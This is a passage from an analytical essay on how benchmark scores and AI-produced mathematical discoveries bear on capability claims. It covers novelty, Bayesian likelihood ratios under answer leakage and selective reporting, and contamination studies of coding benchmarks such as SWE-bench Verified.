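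The difference between right and wrong outputs seems more informative than the low scores. Training a network to sort images into two classes tends to make it represent them as two clusters, so almost any tissue image will be fairly close to one of them. With k = 1000, the median score for correct answers was 0.18 on unseen images from the first hospital and 0.19 on those from the second. Pizzochero and Ratti take this similarity as further evidence that successes at the second hospital are mostly accommodation. But the similarity might also mean that the network ignores most of the staining, in which case the score can't reflect the difference that made the second hospital a new test.

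They found similar scores for ESM-2, a much larger model that Meta trained on data from 2021 or earlier to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. They took 300 proteins that entered a curated database in 2026, hid 15% of each sequence, and examined the 5,583 amino acids that the model filled in correctly. The median score at k = 10 was 0.17 against a sample of 10,000 older sequences. Most proteins that are new to a database are relatives of old ones, so a date after the end of training is weaker evidence of novelty than it appears. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) describes the same problem in over 700 tests built around unfamiliar chemistry or crystal symmetry. In most of them, the supposedly unfamiliar materials lay in regions that the training data covered well.

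How much similarity to the training data matters depends on which structures one compares. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs, which predict how a small molecule, such as a drug, sits in a protein. On 2,600 structures released after the programs' training data ended, the programs were right less often when a structure was less like the training data. However, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, found no meaningful link between similarity and accuracy for 489 unpublished structures involving a single coronavirus protein. AlphaFold 3 placed about 70% of the molecules correctly, including some quite unlike any in its training data.

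These results may be compatible. Kim and colleagues compared only the molecules, while Škrinjar and colleagues also compared the pocket in the protein and the molecule's position in it. Even when a molecule was new, the coronavirus protein was not, since up to 326 of the Kim team's earlier molecules for it were public before the programs' training data ended. AlphaFold 3 missed the change in all 20 cases where the pocket opened into an unusual shape.

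Pizzochero and Ratti think accommodation-like successes have some value. They argue that continued success when conditions change justifies more confidence in a model. If the network had relied on the first hospital's stain, it would have failed at the second, so its success there is evidence that it detects something about cancer. This is close to Mayo's idea of a severe test. They also think a model can be novel without making pure predictions, because its novelty lies in the connection it has found between inputs and outputs. The model may supply a connection where science had none, offer a rival to an existing theory, or just be more reliable than one.

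### Einstein, and systems that work under rules

Pizzochero and Ratti consider the objection that if relying on familiar patterns turns a success into an accommodation, human science might not contain many predictions either. General relativity, for example, predicted that the sun would bend starlight, but the theory depended on facts about gravity already in the data available to Einstein. They reply that Einstein was also guided by principles that did not come from those data, such as the equivalence principle (roughly, that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable from the inside). The theory's claim about starlight was a prediction to the extent that it followed from such principles rather than from the data. Machine-learning models, by contrast, have only generic constraints, so almost everything they output about a new case comes from patterns in their training data.

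This reply works well for the tumour detector, because nobody gave it any principles of pathology. It is less convincing for a language model whose training text includes the equivalence principle and most of the rest of physics. The model learned the principle from its data, but physics students learn it from textbooks and can still use it to make predictions.

The reply also fits poorly with systems that train by trial and error against a checker. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. After training it on human text and proofs, they gave it about 80 million formal statements to prove or disprove, and trained it further on the attempts that Lean accepted. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems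 outside geometry. Lean's rules are specific to mathematics and are not patterns extracted from old proofs, so by Pizzochero and Ratti's own reasoning they ought to count as principles. The rules guarantee that a finished proof is valid, however little it resembles the training data, although AlphaProof still chooses which step to try next based on its training.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains during the test. It generates a huge number of variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and learns by trying to prove them. Because it has trained on these variants before it solves the original problem, a prediction score would probably be low, even though no one gave it the variants' solutions. A low score might therefore mean that people had put similar solved problems in the training data, or that the system had generated similar problems and learned to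 solve them itself. The second would be much better evidence of capability.

Pizzochero and Ratti's definitions also fit long searches poorly, because they concern one output for one input. A system with a checker can fail thousands of times and keep the one attempt that passes, so it can methodically find a result that would take luck in a single attempt. A sequence of steps can also be unfamiliar even when each step is familiar. If a proof has twenty steps, each chosen from ten standard moves, there are a hundred billion billion possible sequences, and the difficulty is finding one that works.

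Researchers disagree about whether training that rewards correct final answers lets models solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared twenty models trained this way with the models they started from, using eight attempts per problem. Problems that the original model failed all eight times accounted for a net gain of at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of mathematics and physics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the newly trained models had solved, and only about five of those successes held up.

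However, the models Yang started from could already produce long chains of reasoning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that when a model had not first trained on worked solutions to the same questions, the same kind of training did expand what it could solve in 32 attempts. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) started from a trillion-parameter model without such preparation. They describe an early phase that widened the range of problems the model could solve, followed by a longer phase that made it more reliable within that range. The distinction between range and reliability may hardly matter for a rate claim. A model that used to solve a problem once in a thousand attempts and now solves it nine times in ten is far more capable in practice.

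### New to the world, new to the model, new in its ideas

A result is new to the world if nobody knew it before. It is new to the model if it was not in the training data or in anything the model looked up. It is new in its ideas if reaching it took a concept or method that people did not already have.

These can come apart, as they did in a famous geometry problem. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He showed that a suitably scaled square grid gives somewhat more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More precisely, he thought the number could not exceed n raised to a power that gets closer and closer to 1 as n grows. In 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed number above zero. (It can be very small, and one explicit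 version of the proof gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸.)

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the proof and traces its ideas. Erdős used a grid of complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers, and got more unit distances by using more and more primes. The model's proof keeps the primes fixed and uses a sequence of larger and larger number systems. Mathematicians already knew how to build such sequences and had used them to design codes and pack spheres. The theorem was new to the world, but its proof relied heavily on known techniques.

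The nine mathematicians differ on how new the central idea was. Arul Shankar thinks the proof shows models can have "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood believes a group with the right expertise would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier and asked for one. Jacob Tsimerman had tried and failed to find a counterexample, and he warns that a completed proof always makes its ideas look obvious.

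To make such disagreements more precise, Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. Since an expert could replace a hint of k bits by trying all 2^k possibilities, his rough formula is 2^k + t, where t is the time needed to finish the proof once the hint is known. The hint "look for a counterexample" is about one bit, or somewhat more here because most experts thought the conjecture was true. Gowers guesses that the full set of hints for this proof is fairly short, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution to a related Erdős problem would need a longer one. He admits he is "speculating wildly", but his measure at least makes novelty of ideas a matter of degree.

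A result can also be new to a model after it has been published. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a harness that coordinates many agents. After the disproof was public, its developers ran the harness on the problem using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, the system produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as the disproof. If the published proof was not in Gemini's training data, this draft is almost as good evidence of capability as the original. But the developers picked the problem knowing that a solution existed, and outsiders cannot search the training data to rule out a leak.

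Chess offers an example of new ideas that didn't come from solving a famous open problem. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its internal numbers for concepts present in its own games but missing from human ones, and turned them into puzzles. Four top grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying examples. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the concepts were real and that people could learn them.

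Language models have a weaker record here. *OMEGA* (2025) describes training Qwen models on three kinds of mathematical challenge. The models improved notably on harder versions of familiar problems, less on problems that combined separately learned skills, and hardly at all on those that required an unconventional strategy. A different model produced the unit-distance proof a year later, and Shankar would probably call its strategy unconventional.

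Most capability claims require only that a solution be new to the model. If the claim is that a system can solve hard geometry problems without being given the answers, it doesn't matter whether somebody solved the same problem last year, as long as the solution never reached the system. Novelty to the world is valuable mainly because it gives outsiders the best guarantee they can get that the solution was new to the model. New ideas matter for more ambitious claims, such as that AI systems will solve problems on which every known method fails.

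### Can an AI system be a discoverer?

Some philosophers would deny that the OpenAI model discovered anything. Bergamaschi Ganapini (2025), in *Can AI Make Scientific Discoveries?*, argues that discovery is an achievement requiring competence and self-reflection, and that current AI has too little of either. On this view, a discovery must show the discoverer's skill in the field, and the discoverer must have some insight into that skill. A child who falls through a hole into Nero's buried palace would not count as its discoverer, because finding it took no skill.

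Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, reply with the example of Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967, she was a second-year PhD student monitoring a new radio telescope when she noticed recurring "scruff" on the chart. She couldn't explain it but kept investigating, and it turned out to come from the first known pulsar. They think it would be absurd to deny that she discovered the pulsar. They propose that a discoverer is anyone or anything that reveals or bridges a gap in knowledge.

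One of Duede and Friedman's examples of an AI discoverer is a system that found a new rule for packing items into as few bins as possible without knowing the sizes of the items still to come. A language model wrote candidate rules, a program scored them, and the system fed high-scoring rules back to the model to improve, repeating this about a million times. The system had no general understanding of mathematics, but Duede and Friedman say it bridged a gap that its human designers could not have bridged alone.

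Bell Burnell is a weaker counterexample than they suggest. She was skilled enough to recognise that the signal was unlike the rest of the record and to gather more data, which might satisfy a modest competence requirement. Their own account also has to exclude the farmers who found China's Terracotta Army in 1974 while digging a well. It does so by treating that find as an accident rather than a success, but that difference is hard to explain without mentioning the finder's abilities.

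They concede more to the social objection that a discoverer needs a certain standing among scientists, for instance as someone others can trust and ask for reasons. They grant that current AI systems usually lack this standing, but see the lack as a historical accident that could change. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) raises a different social concern, that headlines crediting an "AI scientist" hide the people who prepared the data, ran the experiments and supplied the expertise.

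*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) would give a system substantial credit if evidence shows that it produced the central hypothesis, designed the decisive experiment or proof, supplied the main interpretation, and made a contribution without which the discovery would probably not have happened. A claim about capability doesn't have to settle whether the system counts as the discoverer, but it needs much the same record of who did what. For the unit-distance problem, Alon and colleagues report that the model generated the mathematics in one go and people then used Codex, an OpenAI tool, to improve the exposition. Someone who thinks that only a person can discover a theorem can still accept that the model produced this proof.

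## How far a score or a discovery should move belief

Leaked answers and unreported failures both weaken the evidence for a capability claim, and Bayes' rule gives a way to work out by how much. The rule is easiest to use with odds. A claim with a 5% chance of being true has odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, and new evidence changes them as follows:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

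The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains that, for a medical test, this ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. If a test detects 90% of ill people and wrongly flags 2% of healthy ones, a positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 45.

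People who disagree about the starting odds can still agree about the ratio. After that positive result, a doctor who started at 1 to 19 should put the chance that the patient is ill at 70%, and one who started at even odds should put it at 98%.

### A test whose answers may have leaked

Suppose the claim is that a system can do research mathematics, in the modest sense that it solves about 3% of open problems of some kind with one attempt at each. If the claim is false, it solves only 0.03%. Suppose also that a capable system has a 90% chance of reaching a certain score on a hard benchmark, and an incapable one has a 2% chance. These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Reaching the score then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.02 = 45, the same as the medical test's.

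Now add a 30% chance that the answers leaked into the training data, and assume that a leak gives even an incapable system a 90% chance of reaching the score. Its overall chance becomes

0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.284

The capable system's chance is still 0.9, so the ratio falls to 0.9/0.284, or about 3.2. A sceptic who started at 5% should now end at 14% instead of 70%.

Even a 5% chance of a leak cuts the ratio from 45 to 14, because an incapable system so rarely reaches the score without the answers that a leak soon becomes the more likely explanation for its success. Making the test harder doesn't solve this. Even if an incapable system could never reach the score without the answers, a 30% chance of a leak would keep the ratio down to 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

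The assumption that a leak is as good as real ability is pessimistic. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that training a model on six whole benchmarks raised its average score on them only from 42% to 53%. If a leak gave the incapable system a 20% chance of reaching the score, the ratio would be about 12.

### When a developer announces only successes

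If each system gets one attempt at one open problem, a success has a likelihood ratio of 0.03/0.0003 = 100, better than the clean benchmark. But suppose the developer tries N problems and makes an announcement if at least one attempt works. If p is the chance of success on each attempt, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so long as the attempts are independent. Writing p₁ for the capable system's chance and p₀ for the incapable one's, the likelihood ratio of the announcement is

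[1 − (1 − p₁)^N] / [1 − (1 − p₀)^N]

With 1,000 attempts, the capable system is almost certain to succeed at least once, but the incapable one has a 26% chance, so the ratio is about 3.9. With 10,000 attempts, the incapable system's chance rises to 95% and the ratio falls to 1.05. The announcement then provides almost no evidence for this claim, because the developer would probably have made it even if the system were incapable.

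Outsiders usually don't know N, and averaging the ratios would mislead them. Someone who thinks the developer is equally likely to have made one attempt or 10,000 should use a ratio of about 1.1, far below the midpoint of 100 and 1.05. An announcement is much more likely after 10,000 attempts than after one, so the announcement itself is a reason to suspect a large N.

*Phantom Evidence* (2026) treats selective reporting and leakage as two forms of one problem. Selective reporting is like an angler fishing dozens of times and showing only the biggest catch, while leakage is like stocking the pond beforehand. The paper measures how much a reader over-credits the evidence by adding a term for each on a logarithmic scale. The selection term is the logarithm of the effective number of tries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Barnes examined a similar effect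 in science, where a successful prediction counts for less when people make many predictions.

How far a success should move belief depends on how someone comes to hear of it. If an outsider picks a problem in advance and asks the developer how the model did on it, a success has the full ratio of 100, however many other problems the developer tried. *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* discusses the principle behind this, the requirement of total evidence, under which we should take into account everything we know, often including how the evidence was collected.

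Most philosophers accept some version of that requirement, but they disagree about how to apply it. Suppose a study finds a correlation between a chemical and an illness, and we then learn that researchers also looked for links between the chemical and other illnesses. Kotzen argues that our confidence in the first link should stay the same, even once we know how the other studies came out. *Multiple studies and weak evidential defeat* (2017) argues that it can change, depending on those results. Learning that an AI model failed 999 other attempts shouldn't make anyone doubt a proof that Lean has accepted, but it should change their estimate of how often the model succeeds.

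### Reporting the failures as well

When the developer reports every attempt, each success multiplies the odds by 100, and each failure multiplies them by 0.97/0.9997, or about 0.97. For two successes in 68 attempts, the result that Adamczewski and Bloom reported for GPT-6 Astra, the ratio is

100² × (0.97/0.9997)⁶⁶ ≈ 1,370

The 66 failures reduce the ratio from 10,000, but what remains is still far stronger than a single success without a count.

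A full count can also ruin a claim. Suppose the developer admits that its one success came from 1,000 attempts. A capable system would have been expected to solve about 30 of the problems, so the evidence now favours the incapable system by more than 100 billion to one. The same success had a ratio of 3.9 in favour of the capable system when nobody mentioned the failures. (A ratio this extreme mostly reflects the choice between two exact rates. The best guess would be a success rate of about one in a thousand, which neither allows.)

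The table shows how each result should affect the sceptic who starts at 5%.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Sceptic's new probability |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score, no leak | 45 | 70% |
| Benchmark score, 30% chance of a leak | 3.2 | 14% |
| Success in a single attempt | 100 | 84% |
| At least one success in 1,000 attempts | 3.9 | 17% |
| At least one success in 10,000 attempts | 1.05 | 5% |
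| Exactly two successes in 68 attempts | 1,370 | 99% |
| No successes in 68 attempts | 0.13 | 0.7% |

The calculation treats all the problems as equally hard, but real problems vary in difficulty. Astra succeeded on every attempt at the two problems it solved, which would be almost impossible if each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success. Adamczewski and Bloom made 172 attempts at 56 other problems, two to five at each, and none succeeded. So repeating an attempt at one problem adds less to the chance of a success than trying a new one, and the effective number of tries can be much smaller than the number of attempts.

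### How an incapable system gets a proof

Almost nobody finds a hard proof by luck, because there are too many possible sequences of steps. When an incapable system appears to have found one, usually the solution was already in the literature, a person supplied the key idea, or the result contains an error nobody has noticed.

Apparent discoveries by AI commonly turn out to match earlier work or to have involved significant human help. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts entries on a community list of AI work on Erdős problems, with data up to June 2026. On 57 problems, an AI system worked with little human involvement and nobody had found comparable earlier work. On another 24, somebody later found such work, and on 116, people were significantly involved. The categories overlap, and some entries are partial or incorrect results, so these figures are only a rough guide to how often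 an apparent discovery has another explanation.

Both questions and answers can contain errors. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI models 200 randomly chosen conjectures from recent mathematics papers. Some of the models' counterexamples, such as a graph with a single point, were so simple that the papers' authors had probably meant to exclude them. Such a counterexample refutes the conjecture as written, but it shows little about whether the model could have settled the intended question.

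These routes can spoil the evidence even if they are rare. If 1% of attempts produce a false discovery in one of these ways, whether or not the system is capable, the ratio for a single success falls from 100 to about 4. However, other people can look for these problems after the announcement by searching the literature, reading the prompts and checking the proof. If they are so thorough that an incapable system would produce a false discovery that goes undetected only once in a million attempts, an announced success would have a ratio of about 100 even after 10,000 hidden attempts.

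This is why selective reporting weakens the evidence for existence claims much less than the evidence for rate claims. The ratios of 3.9 and 1.05 came from comparing a 3% success rate with a 0.03% one, and a system with the lower rate can still solve an open problem occasionally. One success that survives these checks is good evidence that a system can sometimes do this, even if the developer never mentions the failures, but the checks can't show how often it succeeds.

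This problem affects comparisons between models at least as much. If one developer announces a theorem and its rival doesn't, the first may have the better model, or it may just have made a thousand times as many attempts.

### When repeated attempts belong to the system

When answers are easy to check, many failed attempts need not bias the evidence. Suppose a harness makes 10,000 attempts at one problem, sends each to Lean, and shows the user only the proof that passes. The user still gets the proof they wanted. The capability claim then applies to the model, harness and checker together, and the failed attempts are part of the cost. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that at $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, a solution costs about $10,000 on average. At the same price per attempt, a solution that took 10,000 attempts would cost $3 million.

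This defence fails if people have to do the checking. An expert who read one proof a day would need 27 years to read 10,000, and the expert, rather than the system, would be recognising the correct one. The defence also doesn't cover a developer who tries 10,000 different problems and announces the one that worked. A user usually has a particular problem to solve, and needs to know the chance that the system will solve it within the user's budget.

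### Starting odds

A high likelihood ratio doesn't make a claim probable if the claim was very improbable to begin with. *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Magnus and Callender, 2004) describes a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A test always detects it but gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, about 51 will test positive, and only one will be ill. The test has a likelihood ratio of 20, yet a person who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of having the disease.

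They use the example to criticise the "no-miracles" argument, which holds that our best scientific theories must be roughly true, since their success would otherwise be a miracle. In their view, this ignores how rare true theories may be among all the candidates, and nobody can count the candidates. Counting only the theories scientists now accept doesn't help, because scientists chose them partly for their success, so nearly all of them would be successful whether or not they were true.

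(Magnus and Callender call the starting frequency of true theories the base rate. For AI systems, the corresponding number is the starting odds that a system is capable. That is separate from how often an incapable system gets such results, which the likelihood ratio already includes.)

The same reasoning applies to AI. If only one in 1,000 tested systems could do research mathematics, a system with the clean benchmark score would have a 4% chance of being capable, and a system that succeeded in a single attempt would have a 9% chance. A list of announced discoveries has the same flaw as a list of accepted theories, because both include only successes.

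Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, replies that the objection assumes the theory was picked at random from a population, which is not how the argument works. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, doubts that any purely probabilistic version of the argument will succeed. He also rejects a defence by the philosopher Stathis Psillos, who appealed to cases where one can properly ignore the base rate.

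Henderson's point about sampling seems right for AI systems. Nobody picks a leading company's newest model at random from all the systems in the world, so the starting odds should reflect how its predecessors performed and what the company changed. People will still disagree about those odds, but they have much more evidence than someone estimating what fraction of all possible scientific theories is true.

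Anyone with access to an AI model can also test it again on fresh problems. Magnus and Callender point out that a doctor can follow up a positive result with a better test or wait for symptoms, whereas a true theory will never show further symptoms of its truth. An AI system is more like the patient than the theory. If the patient tests positive twice more, and the errors are independent, the chance of illness rises from 2% to 89%.

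Magnus and Callender think that arguments about particular things, such as whether neutrinos exist, are more promising than arguments about science as a whole, because researchers can often measure the relevant frequencies independently. Physicists looking for the W particle could use other well-tested theories to estimate how often other events would look like it. Researchers could get a similar estimate for an AI discovery by running an older model in the same harness on the same problems and counting its apparent successes.

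Classical statistics does not use starting odds, and Howson accused it of committing the base-rate fallacy. Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, agrees with Mayo that Howson misunderstood the classical theory. Anyone who prefers not to use starting odds can still report the likelihood ratio and let readers supply their own starting odds.

### Problems that nobody has seriously tried

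An open problem may be open only because nobody has spent an afternoon on it. The conjectures that Jenne and colleagues used came mostly from papers from the previous few months. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, at a typical cost of less than $2 per attempt. No experts checked these results. Instead, a fresh copy of the model that produced each result checked it, and 84% were accepted. Of the accepted counterexamples from the first two rounds, the models classed about 60% as "off-the-shelf", meaning any specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try.

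Many of the problems people bring to AI systems are similarly recent. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) collects records of work with AI on open problems. Of the 329 with a known date, 92 concern problems from before 2000, while 36 concern problems first posed in 2026. Older problems aren't necessarily hard, either. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI systems have solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. But he makes an exception for three famous ones, including the unit-distance conjecture, which had been the subject of numerous papers.

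An AI system's solution to a problem is stronger evidence of capability if good mathematicians have already tried and failed to solve it. Suppose half of new problems are easy and half are hard, and that a mathematician who makes a serious attempt has a 50% chance of solving an easy one and a 5% chance of solving a hard one. Suppose also that a capable AI system solves 80% of the easy problems and 3% of the hard ones, while an incapable system solves 10% of the easy ones and none of the hard ones.

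The capable system has a 41.5% chance of solving a problem that nobody has tried, and the incapable one has a 5% chance, so the likelihood ratio for a success is about 8. If ten mathematicians have independently tried the problem and failed, it is almost certainly hard. The chances then fall to about 3.1% and 0.016%, and the ratio rises to about 190.

### What a failure shows

Failing to make a discovery is weak evidence of incapacity, because even capable systems usually fail. With the original numbers, a capable system fails on a given open problem 97% of the time and an incapable one 99.97% of the time, so one failure lowers the odds of capability by only about 3%. A poor benchmark score is much more informative. A capable system misses the target score 10% of the time and an incapable one 98% of the time, so a miss cuts the odds to about a tenth. About 75 failures on open problems would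 have the same effect.

Many failures together are significant evidence. If a system solves none of 68 problems, the odds that its success rate is 3% rather than zero fall by a factor of about eight. But a system that solves 1% of such problems would still have an even chance of solving none of them.

A model can also fail for reasons that have little to do with mathematical ability. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, a model might have found a correct argument but used up its budget while translating it into Lean, especially if Lean's library lacked standard results that the argument needed. Some tests instead require the model to produce an object that a program can check, such as a graph with a certain property. The organisers of one such test, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, estimate that 10–40% of its problems have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect system would fail on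 those.

### When a discovery is better evidence than a score

The better evidence is the result with the higher likelihood ratio for the claim in question. With the original illustrative numbers, a single announced success is better evidence than the clean benchmark score only if the developer made fewer than about 65 attempts. If there is a 30% chance that the benchmark leaked, the success is better evidence as long as the developer made no more than about 1,260 attempts.

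A discovery is likely to be stronger evidence than a benchmark score if capable people had seriously tried the problem, others have checked the solution and searched for earlier versions, and the developer has disclosed how much people helped the system. Readers also need to know the number of attempts, unless the claim is only that the system can occasionally solve such problems. A discovery has the greatest advantage over a score on an old public benchmark whose answers have probably leaked.

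A benchmark score is usually better evidence than a discovery for claims about how often a system succeeds at ordinary work, or about which of two systems is better at it. With a thousand fresh questions, a tester can usually tell a system that answers 80% correctly from one that answers 75%. But if two systems have each proved one new theorem, no one could tell from that alone whether their success rates differ tenfold.

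A benchmark is also better than a discovery for showing that a system lacks an ability, and for measuring abilities that the discovery didn't require. For example, a system that prepares tax returns well may be hardly more likely to prove a theorem about graphs than one that prepares them badly. The proof would then have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim that a system is good at tax returns, even if mathematicians had been trying to prove the theorem for eighty years.

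## Benchmark scores when answers have leaked

The more a leaked answer raises a benchmark score, the weaker that score is as evidence of capability. Researchers have studied this effect closely for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024 and developers widely used to test new models. Each task comes from a bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the project's code from before the repair, and it passes if its repair satisfies a set of hidden tests. The original repair and much of what people wrote about it are public.

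In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that models had trained on some of the answers and that many of the tests rejected correct repairs.

### How the answers get in

Answers to a coding test can leak without anyone being careless. Developers train models on recent copies of popular projects, and those copies already contain the bug fixes used as answers. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six bug-fixing benchmarks and found over 85% of their source projects in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. More than half of the fixes were still in the projects' code.

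The most obvious sign of a leak is that a model can recite the answer. GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact fix for one task when given a few words from its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another task word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a third from little more than its ID.

A model can also learn an answer from text that only describes it. The hidden tests for one Django task required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1. That information was in the release notes, so a search of the training data for copies of the repair could have missed it. Sometimes the question itself contains the answer. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual check of an earlier SWE-bench set, in which about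 a third of the successful repairs were for reports that already contained the solution in their text or comments.

A model with web access can find all this material during the test. To prevent that on the 68 open Erdős problems, Epoch AI gives models an offline collection of mathematics papers instead of web access, according to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

Training on similar tasks can raise a score without leaking any answers. Chatbot Arena is a website where people type in a prompt, compare the replies of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested a model on ArenaHard, a benchmark of similar prompts. When they raised the share of Arena data in the model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model had improved at answering the kind of prompt that Arena users write,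 so whether its score was inflated depends on what readers take it to measure.

### Looking for a leak

Developers can search their training data for a test's questions and answers, but outsiders have to use other methods, such as comparing a model's answers with the originals. *SWE Atlas* (2026) did this for a newer coding benchmark and found that successful repairs by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 shared little text with the programmers' own. This makes verbatim copying unlikely, but a model can memorize the idea behind a repair and write it differently. It can also arrive at the original repair without having seen it, because some bugs have only one sensible fix.

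Another method is to question a model to find out what it has memorized. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified, adapting its questions over 15 turns. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), people questioned the models. They revealed each task's description a little at a time, without showing the model any of the project's files, and looked in its answers for details they hadn't yet revealed. Each model produced such details for more than 65% of the tasks, and part of the actual repair or its tests for more than 18%.

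A correct guess can look like a memorized answer, though. *Cross-Context Verification* mentions a study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on material from their training data, but up to 53% of the time on material outside it. A model may also recite an answer to a problem it could have solved anyway, or benefit from a leaked answer even though it can't recite it.

Researchers can also write a new test to match an old one. In 2024, one team wrote GSM1k to match GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* reports that several models scored as much as 10% higher on GSM8K than on GSM1k. Another 2024 project, GSM-Symbolic, changed the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, and models' scores generally fell when the numbers changed.

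A more recent pair of tests shows how hard it is to match difficulty. ExploitBench asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 100% on it, but only 39.0% on an internal version made from flaws of the previous three months. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, or to 11.5% with looser limits on the length of each attempt. Leaked answers may explain some of the drop, but the internal version has only 20 flaws, all in one component of the Chrome browser, and some may not permit the required attack. Comparing the two versions is therefore a poor way to measure leakage, although the scores support the claim that Astra is better than Sol at this work.

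A related method compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training data ends. GPT-4 easily solved programming-contest problems from before September 2021 but struggled with newer ones. This method doesn't require writing a new test, but the later problems may be harder, and some will resemble earlier ones the model has seen.

### How much the leaks add

Wu and colleagues estimated the effect on SWE-bench Verified with a method that doesn't need access to a model's training data. They gave each model the beginnings of distinctive snippets from a project's code to see whether it could complete them, which would suggest that it had trained on that project. They counted a task as clean if programmers had removed or replaced the repair by the time the model's training data ended. When tested on three models whose training data are public, the method had an AUC of around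 0.9 (1 would be perfect).

They applied it to the ten best submissions as of October 2025. Between 149 and 174 of the 500 tasks were clean, depending on the model, and scores on those tasks were four to eight percentage points lower than on the full set. The top submission fell from 78.8% to 74.7%.

The clean tasks were harder, which explains some of that drop. About 14% of them were rated as one-to-four-hour jobs, compared with 8% of the full set. Reweighting the clean results to match the full set's mix of difficulties cuts the average drop from about 6.4 points to 3.3. Wu and colleagues emphasise that scores on the one-to-four-hour tasks fell by at least 20% in relative terms, but no more than 25 of those tasks were clean. The top submission solved nine of its 25, and solving two more would have almost eliminated its drop.

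The true effect may also be larger, because some of the tasks counted as clean may have leaked. A repair that is no longer in a project's code may still be described in old discussions and release notes.

Chen and colleagues instead disguised the tasks. They reworded the descriptions, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code near each bug without changing what it did. They made three disguised versions of each task and gave them to four models.

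| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Gemini's score dropped the most, partly because it attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Rewording the descriptions changed the other three models' scores by at most two points, while the new names alone lowered them by 6.0 to 7.4 points. On one Django task, an agent found and fixed the original bug in 37 steps. When the task was disguised, the agent took 217 steps to make the same repair, and it spent most of the extra steps exploring.

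The disguise might have made the tasks harder. One object was renamed from "QuerySet" to "LedgerSuite", which would confuse a human programmer too. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model passed 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. If it had lost the same share of its successes as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have passed only 14 or 15 of the disguised tasks. This is useful evidence that the disguise itself didn't make the tasks harder, but it comes from one model and a small number of successes.

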